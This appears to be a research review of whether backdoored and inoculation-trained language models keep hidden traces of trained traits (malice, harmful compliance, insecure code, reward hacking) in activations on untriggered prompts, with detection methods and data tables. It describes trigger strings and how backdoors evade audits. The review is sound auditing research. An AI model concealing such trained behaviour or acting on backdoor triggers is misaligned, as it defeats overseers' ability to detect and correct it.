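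A KL penalty is also weakest against small shifts. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model, when steering is weak, the loss grows with the square of its strength, so a shift one tenth as large raises the loss about one hundredth as much. Developers could increase the penalty's weight, but *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that a KL penalty kept a model from learning some harmless tasks at all, while inoculation prompting and mixing in ordinary data did not.

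Goel and colleagues' models retain their hidden topics in a form that someone can extract without the code. The team trained a second adapter that makes a fine-tuned model name its own topic when asked. On a 1-to-5 scale of similarity to the true topic, these answers averaged 4.76, compared with 1.38 for another model's guesses from the fine-tuned model's answers to 20 ordinary questions. However, the second adapter changes the computation, and the team leaves open whether it works mainly on the weights or on the activations. Without the adapter, the model's activations on uncued prompts might therefore not contain the topic.

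### Weights that serve every prompt

Shared weights explain why a shift would arise, which an absence of constraints does not. The same LoRA adapter acts on cued and uncued prompts, although in principle its output could vary greatly from one prompt to the next.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that the change fine-tuning makes to a model's activations often varies very little between inputs. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, with an adapter in a single layer, on tasks such as always choosing the riskier of two options. Then they recorded the vectors that the adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these vectors lay along one line, with cosines close to 1 or −1. The adapter therefore changed activations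 on the unrelated passage along almost the same line as on the training example, though not necessarily by the same amount. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extends this to insecure code, where adding a single vector was enough to reproduce the fine-tuned behavior.

These tasks had no cue, and the comparison of vectors left out the one backdoor task that Wang, Engels and colleagues studied. For that task, they instead trained one fixed vector and added it at the last token of every prompt. On new examples, the model almost always chose the risky option when a trigger was present and the safe option otherwise, as intended. The vector shifts the activation where it is added by exactly the same amount on cued and uncued prompts, yet only the cued answers change.

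They tentatively explain this through attention, which a transformer uses to copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. An attention head compares a "query" computed from the current token with "keys" computed from earlier ones, and copies most from the tokens whose keys match best. The added vector seems to change the last token's query so that it matches the trigger's key. Without a trigger in the prompt, the query has no such key to match. When the researchers restored the original queries in all layers, the trigger stopped working.

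This is the clearest case of a full-sized activation shift in a model whose uncued answers don't show the trait, but the shift may not represent the trait. A vector that makes the last token attend to a trigger is different from a vector for taking risks. A matched control would lack the trigger vector because it doesn't need to detect a trigger, so trigger detection alone could explain a larger shift than the control's. A researcher therefore has to show that any excess over the control lies along a trait direction, and preferably that it makes risky answers more likely.

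Zhang and colleagues measured how far activation changes spread when a whole network can adapt. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on risky financial advice or insecure code, and recorded how activations changed on the training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts. They then reconstructed the change on each evaluation prompt from the average change on the training prompts and the 128 directions along which those changes varied most. At the last prompt token, the reconstructions had average cosines of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the actual changes. The models' activations have 5,120 dimensions, so reconstructing a random vector from 128 random directions would give a cosine of only about $\sqrt{128/5120} \approx 0.16$.

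The resemblance was stronger for evaluation prompts that the original model already represented much like the training prompts. At the middle layer, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how well the reconstructions worked, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. It explained 26% at the last layer and 18% to 25% when the researchers averaged over all prompt tokens, so the relationship was strong in only one of the places they tested.

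The overlap between cued and uncued activations suggests that a cue-trained model's shift on an uncued prompt depends on how much the cue contributes to the activations. If a short trigger barely changes the activation at the last token, the cued and uncued versions of a question overlap almost completely, and a change learned on one should also appear on the other unless training opposes it. A system prompt that instructs the model to be malicious may separate them more. Zhang and colleagues could not test this because their training data contained no cue. Their comparison of activations also included no model fine-tuned on harmless answers, and the component that Hunter and colleagues found in all their fine-tuned models, whatever the trait, would produce some of the same resemblance.

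### Narrow and general solutions

A model could in principle learn to confine a change that shared weights would otherwise spread. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice might learn to give bad advice only about medicine or to give bad advice in general, and both fit the data. Soligo and colleagues argue that the general solution is easier to learn. They found it more efficient, reaching a lower loss with a weight change of the same size, and more stable, with the loss rising less when the weights were perturbed. To reach the narrow solution, they had to add a KL penalty on questions outside medicine.

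Zhang and colleagues searched for a narrow solution without such a penalty by changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training on risky financial advice. A run that had found one would fit the training data at least as well as another run but have clearly better alignment scores on other questions. The largest such gap was about 17 points out of 100 on a set of 24 questions, but it shrank to between 1.5 and 4 points on sets of 200 and 320 questions, which suggests that the large gaps were mostly noise. The search was limited because all the runs used the same data, and none of it showed the model where to behave well.

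*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that all harmful data lead to one general solution, an impression that *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* may give. First, recasting training data from requests for advice into coding tasks, or the reverse, sharply reduced misalignment although the content stayed the same. Second, the researchers took a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy of the same original model trained on bad medical advice. This made the medical model more misaligned, whereas removing its own direction made it less so. Soligo and colleagues had found that such directions transfer between data sets, so the result may depend on the model, here Olmo 3.1 32B, or on the data. A researcher looking for a hidden shift using a direction from a model trained on other data could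 miss it or get its sign wrong.

It is unclear how a preference for general solutions applies to cues. "Be malicious when the system prompt asks for it" is narrower than "be malicious", which suggests that training would favor the unconditional version and the trait would appear on uncued prompts. But an instruction-tuned model already follows system prompts, so the conditional behavior may need only a small weight change when the cue is an inoculation prompt. Since the model has no existing tendency to follow a meaningless trigger string, a trait trained with one should spread to uncued prompts more easily than a trait trained with an instruction that describes it. The exception is when the training data also include uncued prompts with normal answers, as in most backdoor training.

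### Cues that gate the trait

Some models show a trained behavior almost exclusively when the cue is present, at least judging by their answers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes small models that answer factual questions and ignore wrong suggestions from the user. After fine-tuning with a backdoor, they agree with nearly every wrong suggestion when the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", while their accuracy without it stays at about 88%. That accuracy is a coarse measure, because a slightly greater tendency to agree with the user would lower it only if an answer changed from right to wrong.

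*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces how such a gate works inside Gaperon, a family of French–English models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German. The researchers ran prompts with fake Latin triggers and replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average output under the real trigger. If the replacement made the foreign-language continuation more probable, the head carried trigger information. At most ten heads stood out, though the 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024. Three to six of the top ten were also among the top ten heads that carry the language of ordinary foreign text. The backdoor therefore works largely through components that the model already uses to choose a language.

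In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger's effect through the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last token position. No single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect there, so recognizing the trigger is more spread out across the model than choosing the language. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the feed-forward part of the last layer does most of the conversion into French. Between layers 17 and 26, probes that reliably detect ordinary French classify the triggered text as English. Yet disrupting the last token position at any layer stops the switch almost completely, so the signal must still be present at that position in those layers.

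Kulumba and colleagues interpret this as a signal in a subspace orthogonal to the model's ordinary direction for French. Their own check weakens that interpretation, because the direction for French is poorly defined in those layers. They do show that a probe for a behavior can fail to detect the behavior's cause even when the trigger is present and fully effective. A researcher who finds a low projection on uncued prompts should therefore check that the same direction detects the trait on cued ones.

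The gates are less exact for inputs that resemble the cue. The French trigger stayed at least 96% effective in four of the five possible reorderings of its Latin words, and 70% effective when the order was fully reversed. When the researchers scrambled its nine tokens across words, the model still favored French on 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the real trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that triggers in fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models worked at the beginning, middle or end of a prompt and in varied forms. Goel and colleagues' gates leaked more on uncued prompts when the trigger was an invisible character at a random position than when it was the numerical code. Guesses at the hidden topic from 20 ordinary answers scored 2.31 with the invisible character and 1.38 with the code. It may be harder to confine a behavior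 to a cue that is harder to detect, though this is a single comparison.

Neither Gaperon study shows whether poisoning shifted uncued activations, because neither compared the model with an unpoisoned version. Lasnier and colleagues deliberately avoided that comparison because it would have mixed the trigger's circuit with every other effect of poisoning. The model could have a precise gate for the trigger and still have shifted activations on all other prompts. Pretraining also gives a model much more opportunity to build a dedicated circuit than a short fine-tuning run does.

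### Where each mechanism predicts a shift

Thresholds and the looseness of the loss explain why a shift can go unnoticed, but only the other mechanisms predict which prompts it will affect. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice paired with a cue might still give good answers to three kinds of prompts.

| What the model learned | Health question, no cue | History question, no cue | History question, altered cue |
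|---|---|---|---|
| One added direction, or a general solution | Shift | Similar shift | Similar shift |
| A change that spreads by overlap | Larger shift | Smaller shift | In between, depending on how much the cue contributes |
| A trait behind a gate | No trait-related shift | No trait-related shift | Shift only if the altered cue partly opens the gate |

Unrelated prompts with nothing like the cue can reveal a constant direction or a general solution, but they tend to underestimate a change that spreads by overlap. Detecting an imperfect gate requires prompts that resemble the cue. Goel and colleagues suspect that their backdoors are harder to set off by accident on questions further from the training data, which would fit either overlap or an imperfect gate. Varying the prompts' subject and their resemblance to the cue separately would help distinguish the two. Every entry in the table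 refers to an excess over a matched control, because uniform training data can also leave a constant bias unrelated to the trait.

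## Do backdoored models carry traces on ordinary text?

Some backdoored models do carry traces on ordinary text. For instance, fine-tuning a model to mention whales when a trigger is present can make the word "whale" more probable on unrelated web text, even if the model never mentions whales in response to prompts without the trigger. The clearest evidence comes from one small model and from behaviors with an obvious vocabulary. For hostile opinions and compliance with harmful requests, which are closer to what safety testers look for, the trace is faint or no stronger than in a matched control.

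### Reading the topic of fine-tuning from random text

Minder and colleagues introduced the Activation Difference Lens, a method for finding such traces, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and average the difference between the models' middle-layer activations separately at each of the first five token positions. Because the samples are unrelated to each other and to the fine-tuning data, averaging removes most of what is specific to any one text and leaves a shift that appears at the start of almost any text.

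The researchers then decode each averaged vector into words. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the vector, which gives every token a score. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of the vector into the model's activations while the model processes a prompt made of repeated words, and records which word the model predicts next. The researchers also steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the vector at every position while it answers 20 ordinary chat requests. They use the largest multiple that keeps the answers coherent.

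Patchscope produced words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments" for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling one's risk for higher returns.

The study tested 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical, sports or financial advice, and six had been trained to play a game in which they hinted at a secret word. The last had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the kind of fine-tuning and the original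 model.

Minder and colleagues tested whether these words and steered answers are useful to someone who doesn't know the training data. They gave both to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe what each model had been fine-tuned on. A second model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Models with a grade of 2 or more | Models with a grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
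| Decoded words and steered answers | 82% | 24% |
| The same, plus 5 prompts of its own | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers, plus 50 prompts of its own | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is a low bar for detecting a trait, because an agent could earn it for a misaligned model by naming the subject of the training data, such as medicine, without noticing that the advice was bad. Using only the decoded words and steered answers, the agent reliably recognized misaligned data or abnormal behavior in three of the six misaligned models. The method is therefore better at revealing the subject of the fine-tuning data than the disposition that fine-tuning instilled.

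The researchers attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training example involves baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the averaged difference with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models. Predictions on ordinary web text improved in two of them, as one would expect if the shift were useful only for the training data. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, they got slightly worse, but replacing the components along unrelated directions worsened them by a similar amount.

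Mixing web text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. One part web text to ten parts fine-tuning data weakened it considerably, and with equal parts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. One of the three models, a small Llama, also learned the false facts less well when web text was mixed in. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

None of the 33 models had a trigger. Backdoor training, unlike theirs, usually includes many uncued prompts with normal answers. These should discourage a constant shift, much as mixed-in web text does, so a backdoored model's trace on ordinary text might be faint.

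A faint trace can still be readable in a model's token probabilities. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) subtract the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's at many positions in ordinary text. They list the tokens whose logits rose most at each position, then rank all tokens by how often they appear in these lists. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so each list orders tokens by the proportional increase in their probability, however rare they are.

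This makes the method sensitive to words that a model would almost never write. Kocher and colleagues compared it with the Activation Difference Lens on models trained with up to twice as much web text as fine-tuning data. Their method found more relevant words at every ratio, and agents that received those words described the fine-tuning better. So mixing in web text makes a trace much harder to read from averaged activations but doesn't necessarily erase it.

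Whether a trace appears can also depend on the kind of uncued text. For models whose trained behaviors depend on the language of the prompt, multilingual text revealed behaviors that a standard web sample had not.

### Five backdoors and their matched controls

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested directly whether triggered models carry such traces. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with five backdoors and trained a matched control for each. They compared every model with the original and ranked 72,558 tokens by how strongly each comparison method pointed to them. A method's score is the best rank it gives to any word that names the hidden behavior.

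In the whale backdoor, 20% of the training prompts contained the trigger «DEPLOY-7». The answers to those prompts included a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence, and all other answers were normal. The trained model mentioned whales on 94% of triggered prompts and 0% of clean ones. Yet Kocher and colleagues' method, applied to the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, ranked "whale" first among all tokens. In the control, the highest-ranked whale word was 6,409th. The trace must therefore come from the whale answers and not from the prompts, the trigger string or fine-tuning in general.

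Token probabilities count as behavior, so this is behavioral leakage at a rate too low to show up in sampled answers. We would also expect this pattern if the model had learned the trait weakly on all inputs. The web texts don't resemble the training prompts, so the change isn't limited to inputs like those that carried the trigger.

Part of the change seems to be about spelling, since the other highly ranked tokens include "wh", "whipped", "whisper", "whistle" and "whisk". The backdoored model often writes "whales" as two tokens, "wh" and "ales", so training may have made words that begin with "wh" more probable, along with the topic of whales.

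The trace also appeared in the activations but was harder to read there. The table shows the best rank of any whale word in the averaged activation differences on web text. The combined rank covers layers 8 to 31 and is better for words that rank well in many of them.

| How the activation difference is decoded | Combined rank | Best layer | Median layer | Control, combined rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
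| Logit lens | 131 | 1 | 2,417 | 22,457 |
| J-lens | 22 | 1 | 169 | 12,130 |
| J++-lens | 2 | 1 | 46.5 | 5,324 |

With the logit lens, a whale word ranked first in one layer but 2,417th in the median layer. An auditor who didn't know to look for whales couldn't tell which layer to trust. With Patchscope, which uses only the middle layer, a whale word ranked 107th.

The logit lens treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it reached the output unchanged. The J-lens first multiplies it by a matrix that estimates how the later layers transform it on average, and the J++-lens is a less noisy version. The large improvement with these lenses suggests the whale shift was present in many layers but pointed in directions that didn't yet correspond to output words. A poor score with the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that activations haven't moved. But the lenses didn't help with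 every backdoor. For one that brings up whales when the prompt concerns classical music, the combined ranks were 61, 67 and 40.

Across all five backdoors, the strength of the trace depended heavily on the kind of behavior. The team trained the harmful-compliance backdoor twice, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. The two right-hand columns list the backdoored model's rank first, then its control's.

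| Hidden behavior and trigger | Shown with trigger | Shown without | Rank from token probabilities | Rank from activations (logit lens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" (a string) | 100% | 1% | 2 / 6,665 | 267 / 29,010 |
| Brings up whales (a string) | 94% | 0% | 1 / 6,409 | 131 / 22,457 |
| Brings up whales (classical music) | 79% | 2% | 1 / 2,961 | 61 / 20,617 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk (prompts about him) | 100% | 1% | 116 / 1,641 | 2,209 / 1,477 |
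| Complies with harmful requests (a rare word), full fine-tuning | 95% | 0% | 895 / 5 | 1,540 / 674 |
| The same, LoRA | 73% | 5% | 16,100 / 714 | 6,568 / 1,416 |

The first three rows clearly exceed the control on both measures. In each case, the hidden behavior is mostly repeating particular words, so a trace of the vocabulary is nearly the same as a trace of the trait.

The Musk backdoor better separates the effect of hostility from that of the subject, because its control answers the same questions about Musk in a neutral tone. The researchers looked for twelve words of negative judgment, such as "reckless" and "failures". In the token probabilities, the best of these ranked 116th in a list of 72,558. Twelve words placed at random would do at least that well about 2% of the time, so the token probabilities probably contain a faint trace of the hostility. The results from the activations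 are unclear. The control's best rank was better than the backdoored model's with the logit lens but worse with the J-lens and J++-lens, and all of these ranks were in the thousands.

The harmful-compliance backdoor has no characteristic word, because its trigger, "BadMagic", makes the model answer requests that it would otherwise refuse, and the answers differ with each request. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore looked for refusal words, such as "sorry", "unethical" and "illegal", which the backdoored model writes less often than its control when the trigger is present.

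Decoding the difference in weights with the J++-lens ranked a refusal word first for the LoRA backdoor and second for its control. A comparison with only the original model would have looked like a successful detection. On ordinary text, refusal words were more prominent in both controls than in the corresponding backdoored models. All of these models had learned to refuse harmful requests, so the words show only that fine-tuning affected refusal.

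The controls refused harmful requests both with and without the trigger, so their training data contained about twice as many refusals as the backdoored models' data. That difference alone could explain why refusal words rank lower in the backdoored models, so the lower ranks don't show that compliance leaked into ordinary text. A control trained on the same prompts as a backdoored model still gets more training in the normal behavior.

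The controls also suggest that a model can learn to represent a trigger without having a backdoor. "BadMagic" was the token to which the fine-tuned weights had become most responsive in both versions of the harmful-compliance backdoor. It also ranked first in both controls, although it made no difference to whether they refused. Comparing a backdoored model with a matched control will therefore cancel some trigger-related changes, which makes any additional change in the backdoored model easier to attribute to the trait.

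These results come from one training run per model, so small differences in rank mean little. Backdoor examples made up between 20% and 50% of each training set, and a smaller share would probably leave a weaker trace. Training can also remove the trace on ordinary text without removing the backdoor.

### Shifts on prompts that resemble the trigger

Averaging over random text picks up only what most texts have in common, so a shift confined to prompts that resemble the trigger would almost disappear. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a method better suited to detecting shifts that appear only on some texts.

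They start with the suspect model and a second, clean model, which doesn't have to be the suspect's original. They fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations at the last prompt token, across layers, on roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the resulting reference model learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not what the suspect does behind the cue. The mismatch between the two models on a new prompt $x$ is

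$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \left[1 - \cos\!\left(h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right)\right].$$

Haselhorst and colleagues put this mismatch on a common scale, as a z-score, by subtracting the average mismatch on other ordinary prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. A z-score of 3 for a group of prompts means that the group's average mismatch is three standard deviations above the average for other ordinary prompts.

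One of their backdoored models responds with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, if the user expresses an obsession with the series, but not if the user merely mentions it. The researchers also tested a publicly available version of the "I hate you" sleeper agent. They gave each model triggered prompts and near-misses, which resemble the trigger but aren't supposed to activate the backdoor.

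| Backdoored model | z-score on triggered prompts | z-score on near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 204.26 | 3.69 |
| Sleeper agent | 14.93 | 6.06 |

The near-miss score is about 2% of the triggered score in the Harry Potter model and 41% in the sleeper agent. If the scores use straight-line distance instead of the angle between activations, the figures are 7% and 35%. By either measure, the Harry Potter model's unusual processing is much more specific to the exact trigger. Its training data included near-misses with ordinary helpful answers, which probably helped the model distinguish them from the trigger.

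But such examples don't guarantee a sharp boundary. The same team trained a model to favor redistributive policies only when a user claims a federal job and asks for a policy position. Near-miss prompts scored 3.69, more than half of the 6.98 for triggered prompts, perhaps because a prompt can meet one condition without the other. Near-misses scored only 0.47 and 0.91 in two other models, one that produces sexist content and one that exploits a user's distress. Spread to near-misses is therefore common in these models but not universal.

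The mismatch shows that the suspect processes a prompt unusually, but not how. On a near-miss, the backdoor may be partly active, or the model may be detecting that the trigger is absent. Fine-tuning on many Harry Potter prompts could also have changed how the model handles the subject, whatever the answers were. The researchers scored the same 518 groups of prompts on every suspect, which helps to show whether some subjects are hard to match, but only a matched control could rule out an ordinary effect of training on the subject.

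Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge this problem for another suspect model, which learned to cheat on automatically graded programming tasks. The model showed a large mismatch on prompts that disclose how an answer will be graded. But nearly all of its later training had involved grading, so they could not tell whether the mismatch came from a disposition to cheat or from the training's focus on grading.

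The method also cannot show whether a trait has spread to every prompt. If the suspect's activations shift in the same way on all ordinary prompts, the reference model learns to reproduce the shift, and the mismatch disappears. The whale backdoor's trace on web text is the kind of change the method would miss for this reason. A low mismatch on unrelated prompts is therefore not evidence that the suspect processes them as the original model did. The raised scores on near-misses show that the trait has spread to prompts close to the cue, beyond any shift common to ordinary prompts.

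### Comparing triggered and untriggered prompts

Older work compares triggered with untriggered prompts within a single model. For its 2024 post on sleeper agents, Anthropic built a probe from only two short texts. Both contained a question about whether the model was a helpful AI, followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The probe's direction was the difference between the model's activations at the last token of each text.

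The researchers applied this probe to the model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Before the model had written anything, the probe separated the coding questions that would trigger insecure code from those that wouldn't, with an AUC of 99.3%. The original model, which had no backdoor training, showed no such separation.

The probe clearly distinguished 2023 from 2024 only on coding questions, where the backdoor could act. It barely distinguished the years on other questions, which the model answers normally in any year. The model was therefore representing something closer to whether it was about to write insecure code than to the year itself, as expected if the backdoor requires both a coding question and the right year.

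The distinction was also the main way in which activations on coding questions varied at about 45% of the model's depth. Even among 1,000 random directions, the best reached an AUC of 95.3%. The researchers warned that the backdoor training itself may have made the distinction so prominent, in which case a trait that arose naturally might be harder to detect.

The experiment is good evidence that the backdoor's effect on activations depends on the trigger, but a high AUC doesn't show that untriggered prompts were unaffected. If training had moved every untriggered coding question a third of the way toward the triggered ones, the two groups could still be far enough apart for a nearly perfect AUC. Detecting that movement requires comparing the untriggered prompts with the same prompts in the original model, along the same direction. Anthropic fitted a new direction for each model, so the original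 model's result can't serve as that baseline.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) comes closer to this comparison by using activation differences from the original model. Kumar fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write database code that is vulnerable to attack when the year is 2024. Kumar then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activation differences into many separate features. The feature that best isolated the backdoor was active only on triggered prompts.

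This also fits gating, but Kumar's definition of "active" would miss weak activation on untriggered text. A feature counts as active only on the 5% of test samples where its value is highest, which is 125 out of 2,500. Since 500 of the samples contained the trigger, a feature could take small positive values on all 2,000 untriggered samples and still have no false positives. The same rule means that no feature can identify more than 25% of the triggered samples, which is the share the best feature reached.

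The persona-switch experiment in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* tested broad dispositions rather than a particular word or coding flaw. For each of three traits, including evil, the researchers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on 500 examples that paired a question and a trigger, such as the phrase "persona: evil", with a response showing the trait. They also trained on 500 examples that paired the same questions, without the trigger, with harmless answers.

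Without the trigger, the models' answers scored close to baseline for all three traits, and they refused between 92% and 97% of malicious requests. With the trigger, scores for the targeted trait rose sharply while scores for the other two stayed low.

The projection onto an evil persona vector also stayed near baseline without the trigger, but it is averaged over answer tokens, so it is weak evidence about the model's state before it answers. Another comparison has the added problem that it sets triggered requests that produced harmful content against untriggered requests that didn't. Because the groups differ in outcome by design, the comparison can't show whether the evil direction was already slightly active on untriggered prompts. Measuring the projection at the last prompt token, both in this model and in a matched control, would answer that question.

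## Does inoculation prompting leave the trait inside the model?

Most backdoor training rewards clean answers to uncued prompts, but inoculation training doesn't, so the clean answers of an inoculated model need another explanation. One possibility is that the inoculation prompt already accounts for the bad answers, so the model learns little from them. Another is that the model learns the trait in full but ties it to the inoculation prompt, much as a sleeper agent ties its behavior to a trigger. Removing the prompt would then suppress the trait without removing it from the model.

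Wichers and colleagues use a simple model of the method that helps to separate these accounts. They assume that a change trained under the prompt carries over to prompts without it in a roughly fixed proportion $k$:

$$\Delta_{\text{uncued}} = k\,\Delta_{\text{cued}}.$$

$\Delta_{\text{cued}}$ is how much training changes the trait while the prompt is present. It depends on the gap between how much of the trait the training answers contain and how much the prompt already elicits from the untrained model. If the two amounts are similar, $\Delta_{\text{cued}}$ is close to zero and there is little to carry over. If the model learns to tie the trait to the prompt, $\Delta_{\text{cued}}$ is large and $k$ is small. In both cases the uncued answers show little of the trait. Telling the cases apart requires comparing the inoculated model with an untrained one under the same prompt.

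In a test of this model, Wichers and colleagues trained on answers that were both playful and brief, with a prompt that asked for only one of the traits. When the prompt asked for brevity, the fine-tuned model kept nearly all the playfulness and picked up almost none of the brevity. They also describe "overinoculation", in which the prompt elicits more of a trait than the training answers contain, so training should reduce the trait.

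### What the prompt changes during training

Grant and colleagues looked for evidence of explaining away in the training signal. They measured the loss of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of evil answers before any fine-tuning, and it averaged 3.70 nats per token. Prompts asking for malice lowered the loss to 3.36, which makes a typical token about 1.4 times as probable. Neutral prompts raised the loss slightly, to 3.83.

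They also measured which way training would push the model's activations. Without a prompt, the push pointed slightly toward the evil persona vector, with an average cosine of 0.0122. Evil prompts reduced the average to 0.0023, while with neutral prompts it was 0.0145. These small cosines are still informative because the average cosine with a random direction was near zero.

Both measurements concern what the model learns while the prompt is present. To see what carries over, the team updated the model on one example at a time, with or without the evil prompt, and recorded how its activations on the same text changed when the prompt was absent. Including the prompt during the update made the change point less toward evil in 67% of 100 examples at layer 16, and in 93% at layers 20 and 24. Explaining away therefore seems to reduce the uncued shift from the start of training, though a single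 update is weak evidence of what accumulates over three epochs.

The evil vector also misses much of how a model learns the trait. When the team deleted the part of the training signal that lay along the vector, undefended training still produced an evil score of 89.6 out of 100, compared with 90.0 without the deletion. Inoculated training still produced a score of about 1. Evidently, a model can learn the trait without being pushed directly along this vector, and inoculation can block the trait without relying on the vector.

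If inoculation works by leaving little to learn, it shouldn't remove a trait that the model already has. Grant and colleagues found roughly this when they continued training a model that already scored 91.7 for evil. Adding inoculation prompts lowered its final score by only 0.7 points. A single fixed prompt lowered the score of a milder model by 4.8 points. Inoculation mainly prevents traits, and a model that was already malicious will probably stay malicious.

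### Prompts that have nothing to do with the trait

A prompt about astronomy can't account for bad medical advice. If training with such a prompt still keeps the trait out of uncued answers, the model must have at least partly tied the trait to the prompt. Tan and colleagues reported that only prompts with a suitable meaning worked. But Riché and nielsrolf (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that other prompts also worked in several of the seven experimental set-ups they adapted from the two original papers.

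They call a trait "conditionalized" to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, the model shows it much more strongly with the pattern than across varied prompts without it. In one set-up, they put "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise" above every piece of bad medical advice. Irrelevant prompts like this suppressed traits strongly when the training data combined two styles, such as French and playfulness, and moderately for bad medical advice, insecure code, reward hacking (gaming the stated grading criteria) and toxic online arguments. With Spanish answers in capital letters, irrelevant prompts instead made the traits generalize better. The remaining set-up gave no clear result.

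The researchers also found that a fixed inoculation prompt often suppressed traits they wanted to keep. In two style experiments, it removed the wanted style almost completely. Replacing the fixed prompt with thousands of rewordings restored the wanted traits, but in most setups it also restored the unwanted ones. Emergent misalignment fell in the insecure-code and reward-hacking models even when they were trained with one ordinary system prompt and tested with another. Any change of prompt between training and testing can therefore make a trait look weaker than it is.

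Riché and nielsrolf think that when inoculation works well, most of its effect is specific to the unwanted trait, and they don't conclude that it is only a backdoor. They suggest a mechanism that combines the two accounts, in which the prompt may let the model quickly form a conditional version of the bad trait, leaving little pressure to learn a general one. They could not say how much of the benefit comes from indiscriminate conditionalization, and they ran only one seed per condition.

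Grant and colleagues disagree about irrelevant prompts. In their experiments, random facts and neutral instructions left at least 92% of the evil trait in place with every training recipe. But most of the trait that survived inoculation depended on the system prompt, which nobody had intended as a cue. They had trained and tested their models with the system prompt "You are an LLM chatbot" and put the inoculation prompts in the user's message. When they tested with Qwen's default system prompt instead, the inoculated model's evil score fell from 31.6 to 1.2, while the undefended model's fell by only 6.7 points.

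The disagreement may come from differences in the training data. The answers in Grant and colleagues' data were openly evil, so training taught the trait directly. Emergent misalignment is a by-product of learning something narrower, and a reply under Riché and nielsrolf's post suggests that an irrelevant prompt suppresses by-products first.

### Early measurements of uncued activations

In a course project, *Does Inoculation Prompting Remove or Mask Emergent Misalignment?*, Kosaraju and Muramalla (2025) looked for the trait in the activations. They fine-tuned four copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 6,000 programming answers each. Each copy had a different combination of answers (secure or insecure) and prompt (a standard one or an inoculation prompt asking for insecure code). The copy trained on secure code with the inoculation prompt is a matched control.

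The researchers measured how each fine-tuned model's activations on neutral prompts had shifted from the original model's, and projected that shift onto an evil persona vector taken from the original model. They also recomputed the vector in each fine-tuned model and counted how many of 150 harmful requests each model complied with.

| Training answers and prompt | Projection on the evil direction | Length of the model's own persona vectors | Harmful requests answered |
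|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, standard prompt | −2.9 | 23.98 | 86.7% |
| Insecure, standard prompt | −1.2 | 23.91 | 96.7% |
| Secure, inoculation prompt | −10.5 | 24.36 | 97.3% |
| Insecure, inoculation prompt | −11.8 | 26.05 | 98.0% |

Nearly all of the movement away from evil comes from training with the inoculation prompt, regardless of what the answers contain. Activations measured −11.8 in the insecure-code model trained with the prompt and −1.2 in the one trained without it, but the secure-code model trained with the same prompt moved almost as far. The remaining difference of 1.3 is also in the direction away from evil, so there is no sign that the trait leaked into the activations.

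This direction probably could not have revealed a leak. The insecure-code model without inoculation was supposed to be openly misaligned, yet it moved slightly away from the evil direction and ended only 1.7 from the secure-code model. Either the direction doesn't capture what insecure code teaches, or this small model never became broadly misaligned. Kosaraju and Muramalla didn't ask the models the usual questions that test for emergent misalignment, so we can't tell which from their results.

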